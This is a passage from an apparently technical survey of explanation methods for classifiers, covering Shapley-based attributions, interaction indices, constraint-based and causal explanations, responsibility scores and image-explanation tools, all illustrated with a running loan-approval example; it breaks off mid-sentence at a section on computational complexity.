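### Keeping the formula and changing the game

*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces these results solely to the function v, the average output for each set of fixed attributes. It keeps Shapley's formula and replaces v with a function inspired by the study of voting power. In a simple voting game, a coalition has the value 1 if it has enough votes to win and 0 otherwise. The natural counterpart for explanations gives a set of attributes the value 1 if it is a sufficient reason and 0 otherwise.

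For the original loan applicant, this game gives income and debt 1/6 each and the guarantor 2/3. Income gets 1/6 because it completes a sufficient reason in only one of the six orders, the one where it comes after debt and before the guarantor. For the applicant with high debt, the guarantor gets 1 and the other attributes get 0. In the regression tree, x₁ gets 1 and the other attributes get 0.

In this game, an attribute scores above zero exactly when it is relevant, meaning that it belongs to at least one minimal reason. A relevant attribute completes such a reason in at least one order. Any sufficient set that contains an irrelevant attribute also contains a minimal reason without it, so the set was already sufficient before the attribute was added.

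*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) instead computes scores from the list of minimal sufficient reasons alone. An attribute that appears in none of them gets 0. One simple rule gives every reason equal credit and divides it equally among the reason's attributes. For the loan applicant, income and debt then get 1/4 each and the guarantor gets 1/2. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on explaining the answers to database queries, suggests further candidate measures based on Shapley values.

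The new scores reflect only guarantees. Raising the chance of approval from 1% to 99% adds nothing to an attribute's score unless the attribute also helps to complete a sufficient reason. The scores can also take a lot of computation, since deciding whether a set is sufficient requires a verification query, while an average can be estimated from samples. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) analyses how much computation several replacement functions require and outlines a simple change to the SHAP software that corrects some of the problems.

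Different choices of v answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and that studies should report how they define an absent attribute. One option is to replace absent attributes with those of a single reference input. If the reference is an applicant with none of the three advantages, the loan scores are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, the same as in the sufficiency game. The two agree because a favourable attribute never counts against an applicant in this model, so a set is sufficient exactly when the model approves someone who has only the attributes in that set. Averaging over the population instead compares the applicant with a typical one and gives scores of 1/12, 1/12 and 5/24. Attributes can also influence one another outside the model, which is the subject of the next section.

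### Impossibility theorems

Scores can also mislead when people use them, as they often do, to predict how an output would change if an attribute changed slightly. In a study of clinical trials, for example, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that a large class of methods cannot support such conclusions without further assumptions.

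The theorems cover every method with two properties:

- Completeness, also called local accuracy: the scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output over a baseline distribution.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of single attributes, each attribute gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from a baseline input to the actual input and adds up the model's rate of change along that line.

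A model with only one attribute is enough to show the problem. Suppose incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100 thousand euros, and an applicant earns 50. Compare three models, where x is the income:

| Output | Effect of a raise | Output at x = 50 | Average output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/100 | helps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 − x/100 | hurts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

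By completeness, the score is 0 in all three models. The score can also change while the model's outputs near the applicant stay the same. If the model x/100 instead gave 0 to everyone earning more than 60, the average would fall to 0.18 and the applicant's score would increase to 0.32, although a small raise would have the same effect as before.

The general proof uses the same freedom. Bilodeau and colleagues fix an attribute, a small interval around its actual value, and any behaviour of the model within that interval, such as a rising output. They take a model that depends on this attribute alone. Linearity and completeness make the attribute's score equal to the output minus the average output. They can move the average, and therefore the score, to any value by adjusting the model outside the interval. They can do the same for a model with the opposite behaviour, so a rising model and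 a falling model can have the same score.

This construction requires the baseline distribution to put some probability outside the interval, or there would be nothing to adjust. The class of models must also include the adjusted models, which continue the chosen behaviour with straight pieces outside the interval. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not, because their behaviour near the input determines their behaviour everywhere else. The proof also needs attributes with many possible values, so it does not cover the yes-or-no loan model.

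Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of hypothesis tests. Suppose a user looks at the score and decides between "the output rises" and "the output falls". Specificity is the probability of accepting "rises" when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when "falls" is true, each for the least favourable model. For any rule that uses only the scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

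A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule offers a better trade-off than guessing.

These are worst-case probabilities, and training might rarely yield the models that produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied averages over simple models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is random. Under their assumptions about the baseline, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the model's slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

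They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and computed scores for 20 test inputs per dataset. They used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering an attribute by up to 10% of its range would give the higher output, and to find the attributes to which the output was unusually sensitive. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's slope near the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

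The result on the first task is partly due to how the scores were interpreted. A high score was treated as a sign that raising the attribute would raise the output. But in a linear model with a positive weight, the SHAP score is negative for every input below the mean, even though raising the attribute would raise the output there too. The test could therefore fail even on linear models, although anyone who knows the means can recover the weights of these models from the scores. The results for Integrated Gradients fit this explanation. The method generally did better with a baseline at each attribute's minimum, which no input was below, than with a baseline at the mean. The theorem does not have this weakness, because it covers every way of interpreting the scores.

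Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first state exactly what they want to know and then query the model directly. To find out whether an attribute matters near an input, a program can change its value at random many times and check whether the output changes. If the model's output can change only so steeply, a difference at one point also appears at nearby points, so every query has some minimum chance of finding it. The probability of missing the difference therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of queries. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to detect, with over 90% probability, whether a group of ten pixels affects the output by more than 1%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the size of the group, so this approach suits narrow questions, such as the loan applicant's question about the guarantor, which takes one query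 and returns "approve".

### Scores for pairs

Some questions are too broad to answer one query at a time, and a richer set of scores can help with these. The usual extension gives scores to groups of attributes as well as to single ones. If the attributes in T are already fixed, the interaction between i and j is

δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

This is positive if i and j add more together than they do separately, negative if one partly replaces the other, and zero if their effects simply add up. The Shapley interaction index averages it over all sets T that contain neither attribute, with t the size of T:

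Iᵢⱼ = Σ over T of [ t! (n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × δᵢⱼ(T).

With three attributes, T is either empty or contains only the third attribute, and each case has a weight of 1/2. The original loan applicant has the following values.

| Pair | δ with nothing else fixed | δ with the third attribute fixed | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| income and debt | 1/8 | 0 | +1/16 |
| income and guarantor | −1/8 | −1/4 | −3/16 |
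| debt and guarantor | −1/8 | −1/4 | −3/16 |

Income and low debt complement each other, while a guarantor makes either of them less necessary. In the additive model all three pair scores are zero, so they distinguish two models that the single-attribute scores could not. Income and low debt together guarantee approval, which the sufficient reason {income, debt} shows but the pair scores do not.

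The index's scores for single attributes are the ordinary SHAP scores, which already add up to the full difference of 3/8. Adding the pair scores brings the total down to 1/16, so the full set of scores no longer adds up to the difference being explained. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) gives a further example, restated here in terms of loans. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least two of three advantages, and measure each set of advantages by whether someone with only those would be approved. Every pair then has an index of zero, although the rule is entirely about combinations. Two advantages complement each other if the applicant lacks the third and substitute for each other if the applicant has it, and the two effects cancel. The index for all three together is −2, which is hard to interpret when the output never exceeds 1.

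### Why no index is uniquely right

Dhamdhere and colleagues propose an index whose scores do add up. In the version for pairs, a single attribute's score is its effect when nothing else is fixed, and the pairs share the rest. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) instead chooses the scores that best reproduce v. For each set, it adds up the scores of all single attributes and pairs within the set and compares the sum with the set's true value. It minimizes the weighted sum of squared errors, with no error allowed for the empty set and the full set.

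| Index | Income | Debt | Guarantor | Income and debt | Guarantor and income, or guarantor and debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/24 | +1/16 | −3/16 each | 1/16 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | +1/12 | −1/6 each | 3/8 |
| Faith-Shap | 7/48 | 7/48 | 19/48 | +1/16 | −3/16 each | 3/8 |

Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap both satisfy versions of the Shapley value's four conditions: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable attributes get equal scores, an attribute with no effect gets no share in any interaction, and the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Only the Shapley value satisfies these conditions for single attributes, but many scoring methods satisfy them for pairs.

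The loan model shows why. Its output for the applicant splits into the base value of 5/8 and seven effects that belong to no smaller group. Income and debt contribute 1/8 each, the guarantor 3/8, income with debt 1/8, and each pair with the guarantor −1/8. A final effect of −1/8 belongs to all three attributes together. A list that stops at pairs has no entry for this last effect, so the index has to distribute it. If each pair gets α and each single attribute gets β, the conditions require only that

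3α + 3β = −1/8.

An explanation that uses only single attributes has no α, so β must be −1/24. If it also includes pairs, any values of α and β that satisfy the equation are allowed. Shapley–Taylor sets β to 0 and α to −1/24, while Faith-Shap sets α to −1/16 and β to +1/48. Each method needs an additional requirement to justify its choice, and nothing in the model determines which requirement is right.

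The two indices therefore guarantee different things. Shapley–Taylor gives the exact effect of each attribute on its own. In the loan example, its sums match v for every single attribute and are off by 1/24 for every pair. Faith-Shap spreads the error across these six sets, and its sums are off by 1/48 for each.

Tsai and colleagues argue that requiring exactness for single attributes can make an explanation misleading. Their example is a task for up to 11 people that nobody can do alone. A group of two or more produces one unit per person, minus 0.2 for every pair, because some pairs do not cooperate. With all 11 people, the total is 0. Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0, because one person alone produces nothing. This leaves nothing to divide among the pairs, so they also get 0. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the values of 1 and −0.2 in the rule.

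Scores for larger groups would remove the arbitrariness. With all seven effects and the base value, a reader could reconstruct the complete table of loan decisions. But that list of eight numbers is as long as the table, which has eight rows, and it doubles with every additional attribute.

### Merging attributes into groups

Another approach gives one score to all the attributes in an interaction instead of dividing the interaction among them. In *How does this interaction affect me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) do this with a method called Archipelago. They object that indices such as Shapley–Taylor do not distinguish the strength of an interaction from its contribution to the output. In a film review, the words "bad" and "awful" both lower the predicted sentiment, but together they lower it by less than the sum of their separate effects. Shapley–Taylor therefore gives the pair a positive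 score, which a reader could easily misread as meaning that the words raise the predicted sentiment.

Archipelago compares the input with a neutral baseline, such as a blank text. It tests each pair of attributes for interaction twice, once with all other attributes at their actual values and once with them at the baseline. It then merges overlapping pairs, so if A interacts with B and B with C, all three form one group. A group's score is the change from the baseline output when only its members take their actual values. For example, "bad" and "awful" together get a negative score.

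The groups do not overlap, and their scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. If the model is a sum of separate functions, each of which is zero at the baseline, each group's score is the value of its function. For example, in the model x₁x₂ + x₃, the first two attributes share the score x₁x₂. With p attributes, the number of model calls grows only with p², because Tsang and colleagues assume that no interaction among more than three attributes arises solely from mixing actual and baseline values. This assumption is plausible when the baseline is blank words but less so when it is an ordinary applicant.

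Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, also give a single score to each group of attributes whose effects cannot be separated. Their grouping algorithm takes on the order of n log n steps for n attributes. They illustrate the benefit with the model x₁ + 2x₂x₃ and the input (1, 1, 1), where the attributes are independent with mean zero. All three attributes have a Shapley value of 1, although setting x₂ to zero lowers the output by 2 and setting x₁ to zero lowers it by 1. Shapley Sets gives 1 to x₁ and 2 to the pair {x₂, x₃}.

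Both methods become uninformative when interactions connect all the attributes. When the baseline is the applicant with none of the advantages, income interacts with debt if there is no guarantor, and the guarantor interacts with each of the other two. Archipelago therefore merges all three attributes into one group with a score of 1, and the applicant learns only that the whole application led to approval. In the additive model, it keeps the three attributes separate, with scores of 1/6, 1/6 and 5/12. Archipelago can tell the two models apart, but it cannot show what any part of the application contributed in the loan model.

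### Estimating scores for many groups

The indices for pairs keep more detail, but calculating them exactly requires v for every set of attributes. Thirty attributes form only 435 pairs but more than a billion sets, so a program has to estimate the scores from a sample of sets.

Direct sampling is wasteful because each δ needs several values of v and serves only one group. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, rearrange the sum so that every value of v contributes to every score. For the Shapley interaction index with three attributes, v(T) counts with a weight of +1/2 if T contains both members of the pair or neither, and −1/2 if it contains exactly one. The index for income and debt is then

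½ × (5/8 + 1 + 1 + 1) − ½ × (3/4 + 3/4 + 1 + 1) = 1/16,

as before. The value for {guarantor} counts positively here and negatively for both of the other pairs, so one evaluation updates all three scores.

The SHAP-IQ estimates are correct on average, and the probability of an error larger than ε is at most σ²/(Kε²), where K is the number of sampled sets and σ² is the variance of a single sample's contribution. Halving ε without raising this bound takes four times as many samples. The variance can be large, and according to *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), it grows with the size of the output and the number of attributes in a group. KernelSHAP-IQ, which fits the scores by regression, is more accurate but needs many samples.

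Newer methods save compute by approximating v with decision trees. They evaluate v on a sample of sets, train the trees to predict those values, and compute the interactions from the trees. This works well when few interactions matter, because a group of attributes can have a nonzero score in a tree only if all of them appear on the same path from root to leaf. For example, 1,000 attributes form 499,500 pairs, but a tree with 32 leaves and a depth of five can give nonzero scores to at most 320 of them.

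ProxySPEX, an earlier method of this type, extracts the interactions in a way that can take time exponential in the depth of the trees, so it has to discard some of the detail. Thies and colleagues' method, ProxySHAP, computes each score exactly in a single pass over the tree. It can then correct for the difference between the trees and the real model. Because the scores of a sum are the sums of the scores,

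score for v = score for the trees + score for the error of the trees,

and the method estimates the last term by sampling, much as SHAP-IQ does. On 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude. It also works with thousands of attributes.

The correction becomes less reliable with more attributes and larger groups, where it would be most useful. For groups of k attributes out of n, the bound on its variance grows in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of samples. With 1,000 attributes, keeping this bound small requires far more than 1,000 samples for pairs and far more than a million for groups of three. Thies and colleagues found that the correction can make the estimates worse for larger groups, and they recommend it mainly for models with fewer than 30 attributes. Without it, the scores describe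 the trees instead of the model, so an interaction that the trees failed to learn gets a score of zero, the same as one that does not exist.

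## Attributes that cause one another and outcomes with several causes

Interactions between attributes come from the model's formula, but attributes also depend on one another in the world. A higher income can help someone pay off debts, and only women can be pregnant. The standard definitions allow every attribute to vary freely, so a guarantee has to cover combinations of attributes that no person can have.

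### Impossible applicants

Suppose the lender records low debt only for applicants with adequate income, so two of the eight rows in the loan table never occur. The model approves an applicant with adequate income, low debt and no guarantor. Over all eight rows, the only minimal sufficient reason is {income, debt}. Over the six possible rows, {debt} is enough, because everyone with low debt also has adequate income.

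The usual way to allow for this is to restrict the guarantee to inputs that satisfy a set of constraints C:

for all x that satisfy C: if xᵢ = aᵢ for every i in S, then f(x) = f(a).

Any set that was sufficient before is still sufficient under the restricted definition, and often a smaller part of it is now sufficient too. But Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, point out that the definition also accepts reasons the model does not use. Suppose another lender's model looks only at debt and refuses everyone whose debt is high. An applicant with inadequate income and high debt then has two minimal reasons for the refusal, {debt} and {income}. The set {income} counts because everyone with inadequate income has high debt.

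Other reasons are redundant. If a model outputs yes for anyone who is a woman or pregnant, a pregnant woman has the minimal reasons {woman} and {pregnant}, even though {woman} already covers everyone who is pregnant. There can also be very many redundant reasons. In another of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, the model outputs the value of the last attribute, and a constraint makes that attribute 1 exactly when about half or more of the others are 1. With 21 attributes, all equal to 1, the last attribute alone is a minimal reason, but so is each of the 184,756 sets of ten attributes chosen from the other twenty.

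Their solution uses coverage, the set of possible inputs that match a reason. They keep a sufficient reason only if no other sufficient reason covers all the same inputs and more. For the lender that looks only at debt, {debt} covers all four possible applicants with high debt and {income} covers two of them, so they drop {income}. In the example with 21 attributes, they keep only the last attribute.

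Two reasons can also have the same coverage. The strictest of Cooper and Amgoud's definitions keeps one minimal reason from each group of reasons with equal coverage, and it is the only definition they compare that meets all seven of their conditions for a good explanation. It can still keep the wrong reason. If low debt and adequate income always occurred together, {debt} and {income} would cover the same applicants, and the definition would not favour the attribute that the model uses.

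Coverage also makes the computation harder. A program can check that a set is sufficient by searching for a single counterexample, but to check that no reason covers more, it must show that every set with wider coverage fails on some possible input. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this second problem is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class of "for all, there exists" problems that most researchers believe are harder than those a SAT solver handles. With n attributes, finding one coverage-based reason takes at most n such checks.

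Checking only a sample of m recorded inputs takes less computation. The amount grows at most in proportion to m²n², and the model can be a black box. But the reasons may contradict one another on inputs outside the sample. Suppose a model classifies a mouse as a mammal because it gives milk, and an eagle as a non-mammal because it lays eggs. Both reasons can hold throughout a dataset that contains no platypus, which gives milk and lays eggs.

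### Constraints are not causes

A constraint describes which inputs occur, while causes determine what else changes when someone changes an attribute. {debt} is a correct reason as long as applicants keep arriving in the usual way. But if a relative pays off the debts of someone with inadequate income and no guarantor, that person becomes an applicant whom the constraint had ruled out, and the original loan model refuses them.

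The same constraint is also compatible with different causes. Income may affect debt, because people who earn enough pay off what they owe if they are careful with money. Or debt may affect income, because people without debts can afford to wait for a better-paid job. Suppose that someone with inadequate income, high debt and no guarantor gets a raise. If income affects debt, the debt may fall as well, and the model may approve the next application. If debt affects income, the debt stays high and remains an obstacle to the loan.

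A structural causal model distinguishes these cases because it has an equation for each variable. If income affects debt, for example, the equation could be

low debt = adequate income AND careful with money,

where carefulness is outside noise. To work out the effect of a raise, a program replaces the equation for income with "income is adequate", keeps the person's noise values, and recalculates everything that depends on income.

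### Necessity and sufficiency scores

Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, built a system called LEWIS on this idea. It is named after David Lewis, a philosopher who analysed causation in terms of what would otherwise have happened. For an attribute X with a better value x and a worse value x′, its two main scores are

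necessity = P(refusal if X were x′, given X = x and approval),

sufficiency = P(approval if X were x, given X = x′ and refusal).

Both can be computed for the whole population, a group or one person. In the paper's example, Maeve has been refused a loan, and the purpose of the loan has a sufficiency score of 28%, meaning she would have had a 28% chance of approval if the purpose had been furniture.

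Suppose that the income of the loan model's applicants affects their debt. Of the applicants with adequate income, 60% have low debt, and no applicants with inadequate income do. In both income groups, 20% have a guarantor. Refused applicants with inadequate income have no guarantor. If their income had been adequate, 60% of them would have had low debt and got the loan, so income has a sufficiency score of 0.6. An ordinary contrastive reason keeps debt at its actual value, and in that case raising income alone would not have helped any of them.

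The score can also be positive for an attribute that is not an input to the model. Suppose the lender approves anyone with low debt or a guarantor and does not ask about income. The sufficiency score of income is still 0.6, while sufficient reasons and SHAP scores for the model's inputs cannot include income. This matters for audits of discrimination, since lenders rarely use race or gender openly. Galhotra and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of a shop whose online prices depended on how close customers lived to its competitors. The pricing program did not use income, but people on lower incomes tended to live further from those competitors and so paid more.

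LEWIS does not need the equations, which are hardly ever available. It needs records of decisions and a causal diagram, which shows which variables affect which others. If raising an attribute never turns an approval into a refusal, and no common cause distorts the comparison, then

sufficiency = [P(approval given x) − P(approval given x′)] / P(refusal given x′).

In the example, the model approves 68% of applicants with adequate income and 20% of the others, which gives (0.68 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.6. If there are common causes, LEWIS compares people with the same values for those causes. If raising an attribute sometimes hurts, the data give only upper and lower limits. For example, for the lender with a random draw, the formula is correct under rule A but not under rule B, where some draws help only unqualified applicants.

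### How well LEWIS works

Galhotra and colleagues tested LEWIS on four real datasets and one artificial one. Only the artificial dataset, 10,000 records modelled on German credit files, had known equations from which to calculate the correct answers. In that dataset, age and sex affected the credit score only through savings and the status of the person's bank account. LEWIS's estimates were close to the true values, while SHAP gave age and sex scores near zero. Those scores correctly reflected how little the model used age and sex directly, but SHAP could not show their effect through other attributes.

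The estimated scores also stayed within 5% of the true values when the researchers made age sometimes help and sometimes hurt, as long as the violation, measured as a probability, was below 0.25. LEWIS can also search for the easiest set of changes that would reverse a refusal with a chosen probability. For 1,000 refused cases in the artificial data, it always found such a set with a success probability above 0.9.

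The results on real data are harder to judge, because the main check was whether they agreed with intuition and earlier studies. In records from COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending, additional earlier crimes were more likely to worsen a Black defendant's score than a white defendant's. For a neural network that predicted income from census data, LEWIS ranked class of work as the most important attribute. It also ranked country and sex near the top, because the diagram showed them as causes of class of work. A different diagram would have produced a different ranking for the same network.

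In the loan example, the score can depend heavily on the diagram. Suppose the records are the same, but debt affects income instead of the other way around. Debt is then a common cause of income and approval, so LEWIS has to compare applicants with equal debt. Among those with high debt, the model approves 20% whatever their income, and the sufficiency score of income falls from 0.6 to 0. Without a diagram, LEWIS assumes there are no common causes and reports 0.6.

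### When no single change matters

Necessity scores have a different problem with the applicant who has adequate income, low debt and a guarantor. We again assume that the attributes do not affect one another. The model would still have approved this person if any one of the three had been missing, so each attribute has a necessity score of 0, which means that none was individually necessary for the approval.

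Lawyers know this as a weakness of the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, although most people would call it the cause.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, revised a definition first published with Judea Pearl in 2001. Variables X with the values x are an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

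- X actually has the values x, and the outcome occurs.
- For some other values x′ and some set W of other variables, the outcome would not occur if X were x′ and W kept its actual values.
- No smaller part of X meets these conditions.

In the story about the bottle, W contains the fact that Billy's rock did not hit it. If Suzy had not thrown and Billy's rock still had not hit, the bottle would have stayed whole, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not, because Suzy's rock shatters the bottle whether or not he throws. The 2001 definition also allowed W to include things that did not happen, such as Billy not throwing, so it needed further conditions to keep his throw from counting as a cause. Critics kept finding counterexamples.

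Holding some of the loan applicant's attributes at their actual values makes no difference, because those attributes would have kept their values anyway. The actual causes are therefore the minimal contrastive reasons, {income, guarantor} and {debt, guarantor}.

Actual causes and minimal contrastive reasons always agree when the decision depends directly on attributes that do not affect one another. They can differ when the causal model includes steps inside the decision process. Suppose the lender checks income and debt first, and looks for a guarantor only if that check fails. Each of the eight combinations of attributes has the same outcome as before, so the sufficient and contrastive reasons do not change. But this applicant passed the first check, so the lender never looked for a guarantor. If we keep that fixed and make the income inadequate, the lender refuses. Income is now a cause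 by itself, and so is debt, while the guarantor is not part of any cause.

### Degrees of responsibility

An attribute that could reverse a decision only together with ten others seems less important than one that could do so alone. Chockler and Halpern therefore assign each cause a degree of responsibility in *Responsibility and Blame*. They compare a candidate who wins an election 11–0 with one who wins 6–5. Each supporter of the first candidate is less responsible for the victory than each supporter of the second, because more votes would have had to change to reverse the result.

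For attributes that do not affect one another, the responsibility of an attribute is

1 / (1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other attributes that have to change along with it to reverse the decision. Those other changes must not be enough without it. In the 11–0 election, six votes would have had to switch, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In the 6–5 election, each vote for the winner has a responsibility of 1.

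| Approved applicant | Actual causes | Income | Debt | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three advantages | {income, guarantor}, {debt, guarantor} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| adequate income and low debt only | {income}, {debt} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| adequate income and guarantor only | {guarantor} | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the applicant with all three advantages, SHAP gives the guarantor two and a half times the score of income or debt. All three have equal responsibility, because changing any one of them reverses the decision only if one other is changed too. Responsibility therefore does not reflect the fact that a guarantor alone is enough for approval while income alone is not. Responsibilities also do not add up to a fixed total, so they are not shares of the outcome.

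### The link with diagnosis

In *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, Bertossi (2026) connects responsibility to Reiter's theory of diagnosis, in which a diagnosis is a set of components whose failure would account for a system's behaviour. In this setting, a component is an actual cause if it can account for the behaviour together with some other components that could not do so without it. Bertossi shows that an actual cause and a minimal set of these other components always form a minimal diagnosis, and that every minimal diagnosis can be split into such a cause and set.

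The paper's main example is a circuit of the same form as the loan model, in which an AND gate feeds an OR gate. In loan terms, the model wrongly refuses an applicant with adequate income, high debt and a guarantor. The OR step must be faulty, because the guarantor alone should have secured approval, whatever the result of the AND step that combines income and debt. The OR step therefore has a responsibility of 1 and the AND step has 0.

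Bertossi explains a correct decision in the same way, by treating the opposite decision as the expected one and looking for "abnormal" inputs. If the lender had expected to refuse the applicant with all three advantages, the minimal diagnoses would be {income, guarantor} and {debt, guarantor}. Each attribute belongs to a diagnosis of size two, so its responsibility is again 1/2.

The connection lets researchers in diagnosis rank components, and it lets those studying causes use algorithms developed over decades for listing diagnoses. The gain is smaller for classifiers because Ignatiev and colleagues had already used those algorithms to list contrastive reasons. Computing responsibility also remains intractable in general, even with yes-or-no attributes. Bertossi develops the application to classifiers mainly through examples and leaves attributes with more than two values to further work.

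The result also depends on which variables someone allows to change. If the lender treats the guarantor as fixed, no change to income or debt can reverse the applicant's approval, so the approval has no actual cause.

### Explaining images

Image classifiers are the main application of this theory in machine learning. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) treats pixels as variables that do not affect one another and the label as a variable that depends on all of them. Under Halpern's definition, an explanation is a minimal set of pixel values that guarantees the label in every image under consideration. The set must also include at least part of an actual cause of the label in each of those images that has both the pixel values and the label.

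They prove that this last requirement adds nothing if the pixels are independent and some change of pixels would alter the label. An explanation is then a minimal sufficient reason over the chosen images. Mothilal and colleagues had earlier required an explanation to contain a whole actual cause. By that standard, {guarantor} would not explain the loan approval, because reversing the approval also requires a change in income or debt. Similarly, a cat's ears and nose could not explain the label "cat" if its tail and hind paws were also enough for that label.

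The choice of images matters most for labels such as "no tumour". In the general population, almost every brain scan gets this label, so nearly any pixel seems to make it highly probable. Chockler and Halpern suggest considering only scans of patients whose doctors suspect a tumour and requiring the label's probability to be very close to 1. An explanation would then have to include pixels from every likely tumour site. They note that no existing tool could produce such explanations, because the tools rank pixels by importance and a tumour could be anywhere.

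Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, use a weaker definition in a tool called ReX. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels for which the classifier still gives the original label when a fixed masking value replaces all the others. The label only has to hold for that one masked image, not for every possible background. They argue that requiring it to hold for every background gives much less intuitive explanations of images.

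Testing one set of pixels now takes a single call to the model, but finding a minimal set is still hard. Testing the removal of each pixel on its own is no longer enough, because revealing more pixels can change the label back. The researchers prove that checking whether a set is an explanation is co-NP-complete, and so intractable in general.

ReX therefore approximates responsibility. It divides the image into four random rectangles and runs the model on every combination of visible and masked rectangles. A rectangle gets more responsibility if it needs fewer other rectangles to produce the label. ReX then divides the important rectangles again, down to about ten pixels, and averages the results over 20 random starts. Finally, it reveals pixels in order of responsibility until the model outputs the original label again.

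This responsibility measures what would give a fully masked image the label, while the one in the table above measures what would take the label away from the original. If we treat an applicant with no advantages as the masked image, the guarantor scores 1 and income and debt score 1/2 each.

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other tools on three networks. They applied ReX's last step to every tool's ranking of pixels and measured how much of the image was needed to recover the label. The table gives the averages for five of the tools on images from the ImageNet dataset.

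| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNext |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

Grad-CAM uses the network's internal layers, while the others use only its outputs. The comparison favours ReX because ReX was designed to find small sets of this kind. A test with black rectangles pasted onto images depends less on that aim. With ResNet50, 97% of the average ReX explanation lay outside the rectangle, compared with 85–92% for the other tools.

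The experiments also revealed a problem with a common test of explanations, which deletes pixels in order of importance and treats a quick fall in the model's confidence as the sign of a good explanation. Confidence fell quickly on a picture of a bison with one important region. On a picture of a starfish, ReX found four separate sets of pixels that were each enough for the label, so confidence fell slowly even though the ranking was good. The applicant with a guarantor as well as adequate income and low debt is a similar case, because removing one sufficient reason leaves another in place.

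### The missing causal graph

The main objection to causal explanations is that the causal graph is seldom known. Most applications therefore assume that the inputs do not affect one another. If the decision also depends directly on the inputs, its actual causes are ordinary contrastive reasons and Halpern's explanations are ordinary sufficient reasons, so the causal theory adds little beyond responsibility scores.

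For images, the assumption is easier to defend. Chockler and colleagues point out that covering part of a photograph does not change the remaining pixels. Neighbouring pixels are correlated because they show the same object, not because one causes the other. But in 2024, Chockler and Halpern thought there might well be causal connections between pixels, said that no current approach dealt with them, and called for research on the problem.

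The assumption is much less plausible for loan applicants, whose incomes affect their debts. Galhotra and colleagues respond that every explanation method makes causal assumptions, and that an imperfect diagram is better than an unrealistic assumption of independence. But drawing a diagram takes considerable judgement. They took the diagrams for three of their datasets from earlier papers, and for data on drug use they treated country, age, gender and ethnicity as causes of everything else. Data can rule out some diagrams but cannot always show which of two attributes causes the other, as the two explanations for the lender's records illustrate.

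The causal graph inside a model is easier to obtain. Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, study networks whose neurons either fire or do not fire at each time step. They turn the wiring into a causal model with one yes-or-no variable per neuron and time step, then use solvers to find sufficient reasons for the labels of handwritten digits. The network's weights determine every equation in the causal model, so none has to be guessed. Similarly, a lender could publish the order of its checks, which would settle whether the guarantor was a cause of the approval. But finding out whether a raise would reduce an applicant's debt would require studying the applicants.

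## How hard it is to compute a guaranteed explanation

A lender with access to its own network's weights has all the information it needs to find sufficient reasons, because the weights determine every decision, but it may not have enough time to compute them. Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the number of steps grows with the length of the input, here the description of the model and the applicant's attributes. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. Going through every combination of n yes-or-no attributes takes 2ⁿ steps, so each extra attribute doubles the work.

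### One question with two quantifiers

Suppose the lender wants a short explanation of an approval and asks: is there a set of at most k attributes such that, for all completions of the application, the approval stands? In symbols:

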